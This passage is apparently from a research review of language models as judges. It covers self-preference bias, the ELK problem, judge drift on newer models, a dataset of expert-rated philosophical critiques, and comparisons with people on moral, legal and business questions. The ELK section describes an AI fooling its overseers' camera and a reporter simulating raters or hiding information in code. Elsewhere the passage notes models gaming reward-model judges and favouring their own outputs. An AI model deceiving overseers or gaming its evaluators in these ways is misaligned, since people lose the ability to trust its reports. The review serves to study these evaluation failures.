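These results suggest that self-preference, when it isn't just uncertainty, comes mainly from shared style or opinions and from explicit labels. The cause matters little to a developer choosing between models, since the ranking is skewed either way. On HealthBench, where the reference was the majority view of five models, Pombal and colleagues found shifts of up to 10 points. Clear criteria didn't remove the bias. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written it, although it judged 97% of the tests correctly overall. A majority vote of judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

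### Predicting the rater or judging the case

A learned judge may eventually detect things that its raters miss. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could get such a model to report this information. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would produce perfect-looking footage even if a thief had taken the diamond. The AI must represent the trick somewhere to predict the footage correctly, so the developers train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

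The developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can label. It could learn to translate the information inside the AI into an answer, which Christiano and colleagues call *direct translation*. It could also learn *human simulation*, which is predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. When people can tell what happened, both methods give the same answers and have the same loss. They give different answers only when people are fooled, which is when the developers need the reporter.

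Consistent labelling mistakes further favour a reporter that predicts the raters over one that reports the truth. Suppose raters are wrong in 2% of the training cases, always because of the same camera trick. A reporter that gives the truth with 98% confidence has an average loss of about 0.10, while one that predicts the raters perfectly has a loss of zero. More labels from the same raters would only increase the advantage of simulating them. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because no model can predict them. Evans and colleagues' clairvoyant model incurred the same kind of penalty for predicting the truth.

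For value-laden questions, a developer may want a judge that predicts what a person would say, provided that the person has seen the relevant facts and thought about them. But a judge trained on quick ratings of lectures may detect a forged source and still give the lecture a high score, because the raters would not have noticed the forgery.

Better evidence for the raters is one remedy. Christiano and colleagues favour installing more cameras and choosing more attentive people, but they worry that a capable enough system would find plans that fool them all. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would go on telling the truth in hard ones, since the AI has already worked out what is happening and only has to translate it. What they lack is a reason to be sure. In 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for training methods that would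 rule out human simulation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals, along with ways in which each could fail:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the truth | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI work out what is happening | True answers carry information that is missing from the footage | The reporter could pass on the information in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check |
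| Penalise sudden changes in the answers when the situation barely changes | A person's verdict flips once a trick becomes too fast for the camera, but the truth doesn't | A tiny change inside the AI may represent a large change in the world |
| Limit how much of the AI's internal information the reporter can use | The reporter could read the facts directly, without working through what the camera shows | Predicting the person may sometimes require less information |

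The organisation awarded 32 prizes but did not consider the problem solved. It rejected a method if there was a single conceivable counterexample. Such counterexamples don't show how often real training produces a human simulator, and a method that could fail in theory might work well in practice.

Fein and colleagues' work on sycophancy offers a limited real-world parallel. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they could identify the correct one. This doesn't show that the models were simulating a rater, since they may only have learned that agreement tends to win. Either way, the score would have misled a developer who relied on it, even on questions the model could get right.

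### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

Developers can also train an LLM judge to give better verdicts, often by having it imitate a stronger model's explanations of correct verdicts. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges assess answers from newer models. Each comparison paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to a difficult maths problem with a known solution. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. The researchers trained each of three language models in three ways, making nine judges, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the correct answer whichever answer came first.

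All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on newer answers instead, eight of the nine did better on newer answers than on older ones, which suggests that the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. The retrained judges also beat the original ones on newer answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and most lost little on older answers. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers gave much of the same benefit as training one from scratch.

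Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, Singh and colleagues found that judges did worse on answers to questions they had never seen than on fresh answers to questions from the training data, by as much as 10.2 points. This may be because a judge learns the solution to a training question and can then recognise it in a new answer.

That shortcut is useful for a benchmark that reuses its questions, but not for a conference, where every paper is new. A developer who tests a judge on new answers to old questions may therefore overestimate how well it will do on new questions. With maths problems, an answer key can reveal the drop in accuracy. If the judge was fine-tuned on experts' ratings of philosophical critiques, the developer can detect the drop only by collecting more expert ratings.

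## Rating philosophical arguments: models against experts

An answer key shows when a judge of maths solutions is getting worse, but philosophical questions, such as whether people have free will, have no answer key. To compare models with experts on such questions, researchers need something that experts can judge more reliably than the answers themselves. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore has raters read a text that takes a position, then a critique of it, and score how good the critique is.

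### Why they rate critiques

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Bob could reply that our intuitions about trolley cases depend on more than consequences, or that utilitarianism has problems when infinite amounts of well-being are at stake. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley reply is more central, but relies on intuitions that Alice may not share. They can also agree that the infinity reply is harder to dispute, but nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

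Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important. They give less support for their further assumption that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. Someone could rate every critique of utilitarianism perfectly and still not know how to weigh twenty of them against the arguments in its favour. So a model that rates arguments as well as experts do matches them on only part of philosophical judgement.

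Raters also can't always avoid taking a side. If a position depends on the existence of God and a critique simply denies that God exists, the rater has to decide how plausible the denial is. Another position in the dataset is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and the raters didn't always agree on how much weight to give them.

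The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects that include ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
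| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that halves the reader's confidence in X has a strength of 1/2. The product is 1/6, which matches the fall in the chance of Z from 75% to 62.5%.

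Raters start the overall score from this product, then adjust it for things like insight, errors and padding. Under the rubric, an appeal to what most philosophers think earns no credit for strength. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible:

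1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting that somebody holds a moral belief doesn't commit the speaker to it. A better critique is that the argument works only if the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is itself a moral claim. Three experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1.

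Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the mistaken critique 0.9. Its explanation covered all seven scales in order and noted that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that the belief's content covertly introduces an "ought". This was one of the model's largest errors, so it doesn't show how often the model goes wrong. But Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of model failures, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

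### Turning ratings into a score

Cooper and colleagues mainly compare models by their *weighted ranking error*, which is based on whether a model puts two critiques of the same position in the right order. Suppose an expert gives the critiques 0.45 and 0.43. The loss is 0.02 if the model scores the second higher, 0.01 if it scores them equally, and zero if it scores the first higher. The penalty for misordering such close pairs is small because the expert's preference may be noise. If the expert had given the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 and 1, reversing them would produce a loss of 1. The researchers average the losses for each position, then average across positions.

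This measure doesn't account for how high the scores are. Claude Opus 4 would not be penalized for its score of 0.9 as long as it gave the better critique 0.95. Mean squared error does account for this, but it rewards models for keeping their scores close to the average. Only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3.

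Cooper and colleagues therefore use a second measure as well, based on the gaps between two sets of ratings of the same critique:

distance = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead-weight gap + 0.05 × single-issue gap

If the human rater found a critique very unclear, only the gaps in clarity and overall score count towards the distance between ratings. For the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Claude Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on centrality × strength and 1 on correctness. Weighted, these gaps give a distance of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. The distance between Cooper and Chi Nguyen, another rater, was 0.045.

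### Experts before and after discussion

To find out how reliable the ratings were, Cooper and three co-authors separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two other people rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, and more time discussing them in writing. The instructions were to change a rating only because of a substantive point, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues took the average of everyone's final ratings as the best available answer:

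| | Distance from the average final rating |
|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after double-checking | 0.077 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

GPT-5, the best model in the study, was further from the final average than any expert's first attempt. The gap was smaller on the critiques that all six people rated, where GPT-5's distance was 0.153, compared with 0.149 for the worst first attempt.

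The comparison favours the experts, because the average includes their own ratings and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion. It is fairer to ask who came closest to Cooper's first ratings, using every critique that Cooper and a given colleague both rated:

| Colleague | Critiques in common | Colleague's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
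| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Each colleague was 22% to 33% closer than GPT-5. The experts' advantage therefore doesn't depend on the discussion, although it is smaller than it appears in the first table.

Even a perfect judge would appear to make errors when tested against hasty labels. On the 52 critiques, a judge that reproduced the final average exactly would be at a distance of 0.126 from Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5. Its distance from Cooper's double-checked ratings would be only 0.079. A developer who had only the first ratings could easily mistake the error in them for a weakness in the model.

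A second look by the same person was also worth the time. Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes, although some ratings took more than 30, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the announcement of the dataset's first release. The meetings added about nine minutes per critique for each person present. Double-checking reduced Cooper's distance by 0.046, at least 70% of the total improvement from first to final ratings. Cooper could also see the best LLM judges' verdicts while double-checking, but thought that rereading helped far more.

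### Three disagreements that remained

Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. They had often arisen because one rater read the position or the critique differently, or expected more detail before counting a position as refuted. In one case the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This is only one case, but it is the study's most direct evidence that people can judge an argument without first agreeing on its conclusion.

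Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned the view that only active interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. It compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth. On this view, the first is free to walk and the second is not, which seems odd when both have lived with the same constraint. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison.

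The third was about a proposal to mix ethnic groups evenly across residential districts, relocating households if necessary. The critique says that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. One rater gave the critique 0.13 and another gave it 0.70. They disagreed about how far the proposal had already accounted for this objection. Anyone who suggests forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's choices.

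Spending more hours might not resolve disagreements like the last two, which may come from stable differences in what people find compelling. A model trained on one expert's ratings will learn that expert's side of these disagreements. In this dataset, Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The other raters were three co-authors and two people thanked in the paper for their help. People who work together may share unquestioned assumptions, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have produced different results.

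### How models have scored

The paper's model scores are from 2025. They compare models with Cooper's ratings on 856 pairs of critiques:

| Model | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

More capable models were generally better judges of philosophy. Cooper and colleagues had worried that they might not be, because training a model to please users could make it agree too readily, and safety training could make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

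Extra reasoning barely helped. Several models can spend additional time "thinking" before they answer, and this made some of them slightly better and others slightly worse:

| Weighted ranking error | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

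These differences are mostly small compared with the margins of error, which are about 0.02. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even those without the extra thinking wrote out some reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train the extra thinking mainly on maths and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

The test may underrate the models for two reasons. The prompt for the ranking test included the guidance on the overall score but not the rest of the rubric, so the models lacked several rules that the experts followed. The researchers also deliberately added critiques on which their best LLM judges disagreed, and some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. Models would probably make fewer mistakes on a random sample of critiques.

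Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions by August 2026. A model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

The team estimates from how closely the experts agree that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. If most critiques had a single rater and the disagreements were pure noise, that ceiling would imply a correlation of about 0.85², or 0.72, between two raters. This is far higher than the 0.29 implied for reviewers on different NeurIPS committees. But the dataset includes both worthless and devastating critiques, which are easier to agree about than papers close in quality.

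Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the team's overall index, at 73.6. The philosophical critiques make up 60% of that index, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up the rest. The model must therefore have scored at least 56 on the critiques, even if it got full marks on the other two tests. The team says the best models are still well below the ceiling of 85, but loosely expects them to start approaching it around August 2027. Even then, the dataset can't show whether a model judges better than the experts, because their ratings are the standard.

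Smaller models remain much weaker. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) used the dataset to check whether training models to avoid risk had harmed their reasoning about arguments. The training had no measurable effect, but the paper's two Gemma 4 models were 0.36 and 0.32 away from the expert ratings before it began. GPT-5 was 0.21 away in the 2025 paper, though on a different selection of critiques.

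### Other philosophers, and a more lenient model

A study by a separate group supports the finding that models rate arguments too generously. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 find counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie", and repair the definitions. Given "A game is an activity done for fun", the model might point to a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. Five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) then judged whether 60 of the counterexamples worked, and so did Claude Opus 4.5.

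The people accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and the model accepted 60%. Counting each person's verdict on each counterexample separately gives 300 comparisons with the model:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Model rejects | 12 | 108 |

The model accepted most of what people accepted, but also nearly half of what they rejected. In one case, it accepted that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. Four of the five people said it isn't a game.

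The usual agreement statistics don't show this leniency. On average, a person agreed with the model 64% of the time and with another person 68%. Cohen's κ, which adjusts for chance, was slightly higher with the model, at 0.33 compared with 0.27. Two people who each accept about a third of the counterexamples will often agree by chance, because both usually say no. The model accepts 60%, so it agrees with them by chance less often, and the same rate of agreement gives a higher κ. On this sample the model would approve nearly twice as many counterexamples as a philosopher would, but a developer who looked only at the agreement figures might conclude that it could replace one.

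The model may be right in some of the 96 cases. People often gave brief, intuitive verdicts, such as "seems totally fine", and they disagreed with one another about a third of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the counterexamples, so its leniency could partly come from a preference for its own work.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

The leniency is fairly easy to reduce. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 follow-up from the team behind the dataset, describes an attempt to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model, on the experts' ratings.

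The experts had mostly recorded scores without explanations, so there was little written reasoning for the model to imitate. The team therefore asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability it gave to each. If it gave a 60% chance to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating would be 7.4. Training moved these probabilities towards a bell-shaped curve centred on the expert's score. This penalised near misses only slightly, and it stopped the model from producing a middling average by dividing the probability between the two extremes.

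Both models had higher ranking error when they answered without reasoning. Before any training, Qwen's error was 0.108 when it answered immediately and 0.100 when it reasoned first. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it. Reasoning may help newer models more than it helped those of 2025, although the results with reasoning are also averages of three attempts, which would reduce noise.

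The team divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained model beat the original every time. It closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The clearest results are for critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Critiques rated 0.1 or lower by the expert | Number | Original model's average score | Given 0.9 or more by the original model | Given 0.9 or more by the trained model |
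|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for a good argument. But the researchers chose some of the model-written critiques because other LLM judges had overrated them, and the gap between 29% and 10% could also reflect that choice.

The trained model could have achieved these results by learning to recognise machine-written prose. In this dataset, the models' critiques are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' long critiques are almost always strong. Hiding the source from the raters doesn't solve the problem, because the style often gives it away. To test for this, the team paraphrased the critiques. The trained model kept its advantage and gave the paraphrases nearly the same scores as the originals, so it wasn't relying on particular wording.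 It could still be relying on something that paraphrasing preserves, such as the kind of point models tend to make. A harder test would use many strong critiques by models and many weak ones by the researchers.

Translating the critiques into Mandarin gave more mixed results, and in two of the five test sets the trained model did worse than the original. This may be because training stopped too early. The team tried four times as many passes through the data for one of the test sets:

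| Ranking error on one test set | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer run used only 262 rated critiques. Rating each one once would take about 44 hours at ten minutes per critique, so a small team could repeat this for another subject.

The team hopes to use such judges as reward models for training other models to write better arguments. It hasn't tried this yet, and expects the trained models to find ways of getting high scores without reasoning well. The trained judge gave top marks to none of the 58 worthless model-written critiques, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Even if it were 1%, a model that produced 100 worthless critiques would have a 63% chance of getting a top mark for at least one, and training would then reward it for writing more like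 that one.

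## Moral, legal, business and research judgements: models against people

The experts who rated philosophical critiques took their time. In other subjects, the human judgements that researchers compare with models range from gut reactions to answers that took several hours each. A model that disagrees with a person's gut reaction may be closer to careful judgement than the person is, so how long people spent matters as much as how far the model's answers differ from theirs.

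### Moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine website asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill if it couldn't avoid killing someone. It collected roughly 40 million decisions, most of them probably quick. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a later study with wording close to the website's, told participants to answer on gut instinct.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They began with formulas that give each group a value. One formula adds up a fixed worth for each character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. Another subtracts points if saving the group would mean swerving or if the group is crossing illegally, and a third does both. The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers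 also use for reward models, then converts the difference between the two groups' values into the chance that a person saves one group and not the other.

The researchers also trained a neural network on the same information and let it combine the details in any way.

| | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and penalties | 75.6% |
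| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up the most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an upper limit on the score of any model that knows nothing about the person answering. It is slightly too high because the lookup is tested on the same answers it was built from, so it would score 100% on a dilemma that only one person saw. Most of the network's errors therefore come from people disagreeing with each other.

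The best of the three formulas is only 1.2 points less accurate than the network overall, but it was badly wrong about some dilemmas. In one, the car could stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal. Of the 2,541 people who answered, 30% chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%. The formula predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in worth it gave a person and an animal. Getting a 70–30 split like this one backwards lowers accuracy on those dilemmas from 70% to 30%, but if such dilemmas make up 3% of the total, overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points.

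Agrawal and colleagues used the network to find these failures and repair the formula. They added a rule that favours people over animals, then found that the new formula made errors when the person was a criminal. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved the human 11% to 28% less often when the human was a criminal. After four rounds of repairs, the formula was as accurate as the network.

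Agrawal and colleagues compared the formula with the network because the recorded answers were sometimes a worse guide to what people think. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% made that choice, and the network predicted 17% for this one. Agrawal and colleagues call the record noisy, but sampling error with 649 independent answers would be about 1.5 percentage points, too small to explain the gap. A display fault or one visitor answering hundreds of times seems more likely. Either way, the network's 17% was probably closer to what people think than the recorded 99.4%.

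The network is the better guide when its typical error is smaller than the sampling error in the recorded share of people's choices. Suppose 25% of people would make a certain choice, and the network's estimate is typically off by 3 percentage points. If 100 people have faced the dilemma, the recorded share will typically be off by √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or 4.3 points, so the network is better. With 2,500 people, the recorded share will typically be off by only 0.9 points, which makes it more accurate than the network.

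Neither is a guide to what people would think after reflection. When it was unclear whether a pedestrian in the car's path was crossing legally, participants tended to give women and athletes the benefit of the doubt, but they treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally. Many participants might reject this pattern if they saw it, but a perfect predictor of their choices would reproduce it.

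Language models can have more clear-cut preferences than people. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-4 and other models of the time. The models mostly leaned the same way as people, for instance towards saving more lives, but more strongly. This can raise their agreement rate with people. If 80% of people would save the larger group, a model that always does so agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the model has the higher agreement rate even though it never gives the minority's answer.

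Such results also depend on how researchers present the options. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used more realistic dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Another version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first experiment with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a cost-benefit calculation conflicted with a moral rule, they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing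 nothing over acting. The same preference appeared in a second experiment with 490 people. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whichever action the question described.

The tendency to answer "no" is a clear fault, because a model that answers "no" to both "Should the hospital continue the trial?" and "Should the hospital stop the trial?" has contradicted itself, whatever the right answer is. A preference for inaction is harder to assess, because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The models were compared with ordinary members of the public, so the comparison shows that models favour inaction more than the public typically does. People who thought about the dilemmas for a day might come to favour inaction more or less.

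Asking people which verdicts they prefer wouldn't be enough to show whether models or people judge better. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of who had actually written them. They still tended to favour the AI's judgements in the more complex scenarios.

### Court cases

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) supported the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more.

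Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o and got the opposite result, with precedent strongly affecting the model's decisions and sympathy not affecting them. Law students had decided in much the same way as the model. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, describe several attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

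The human results are imprecise. With 16 judges in each group, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 35 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect of precedent. A second experiment also complicates the idea that judges follow their sympathies. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

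The judges in that case had to decide which state's law should apply. Some had to follow a traditional rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow a modern standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A later summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), reports that judges were less predictable than expected even under the rule, and that those given the standard tended to decide as if they had been given the rule. AI models that took the same test made no legal mistakes and were completely consistent, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

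In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran a broader comparison, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They gave short scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, which is more than Posner and Saran achieved, but they remained far more rigid than people.

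### Whether strictness is a mistake

A lawyer trying to predict how a federal judge will rule needs a model that is swayed when judges are swayed. GPT-4o's strictness is an error by that standard, but someone who wants the law applied as written would say the judges made the errors. Posner and Saran think that whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge than the humans may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in legal philosophy.

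They give some weight to the comparison with students. Few people would want law students to be judges, so a model that decides cases as students do may lack something that judges learn from experience. But judges can be better than students overall and still have picked up some bad habits. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to personal characteristics that the experimenters had chosen because they were legally irrelevant. Judges might well be embarrassed to learn that likeable defendants did better in their court.

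Discretion is easier to defend when a rule leads to a result that its makers would not have wanted, or when the law requires a judgement. Two judges can weigh a dispute's connections to Kansas and Nebraska differently without either breaking the law. A count of departures from the expected answer can't distinguish such disagreement from carelessness. The judges' written reasons might help, but Posner argues that published reasons are often an "official story" that differs from how judges actually decide. Models learn from that story, which could explain why they follow it so closely.

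Katz and Zamir's results point to a less debatable fault. Most people think that law and justice should both carry some weight, but the models gave almost none to whichever one the instructions left out. Neither instruction would give a court the balance that people strike between the two.

Models seem to match legal experts better when both are applying formal legal rules. Posner marked a large contracts exam, and ChatGPT then marked the same papers with little guidance. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports a very high correlation between the two sets of grades. An exam mostly tests whether students can apply legal rules, so a marker that sticks strictly to those rules is at no great disadvantage.

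### Sentences, verdicts and reasonable people

Consistency can make a model look more accurate than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who chose sentences in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

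Suppose the judges' sentences average 10 years, with a standard deviation of 3, and a model always gives 12. The model misses the average by 2 years and a typical judge misses it by 3, so the model scores better. Yet replacing the judges with the model would add 2 years to the average sentence. A model can do well on this test despite any bias smaller than the spread of the judges' sentences. Models' average judgements can differ greatly from people's. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people.

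For some legal questions, the standard is what ordinary people think, so a quick lay intuition may be a better target for a model to predict than an expert's considered view. Courts decide, for example, whether a driver's speed was reasonable, or what an advertisement would mean to the people who see it. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* asks whether AI can predict such judgements and describes the weaknesses of the existing methods. Critics accuse judges of relying on the intuitions of an elite, juries have biases of their own, and only wealthy litigants can afford surveys.

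Judges have begun to experiment with models for questions about ordinary meaning. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't decide the case. The judge would need to compare the model's answers with survey results on similarly doubtful questions to know whether to trust them. A model could match public opinion almost perfectly across a mixture of cases because most of them are obvious, but people rarely go to court over obvious cases.

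### Business decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most careful comparisons between an LLM judge and people. For the paper, 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. A typical question takes about 200 words to describe a problem in a particular European market, such as a German staffing decision that involves a works council. The expert who wrote each question also listed 5 to 10 things that a good answer should do.

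Six models answered every question. Two experts then assessed all six answers without knowing which model had written which. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on domain knowledge, fit with local conditions, reasoning, communication and practicality. They also marked each checklist item as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and ranked the six answers. This took each expert about five hours per question, or about 4,130 hours in total for two experts on each of 413 questions.

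An answer "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the six models, carried out the same assessments as an LLM judge:

| | Solved, according to experts | Rubric score from experts | Rubric score from LLM judge | Checklist score from experts | Checklist score from LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
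| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

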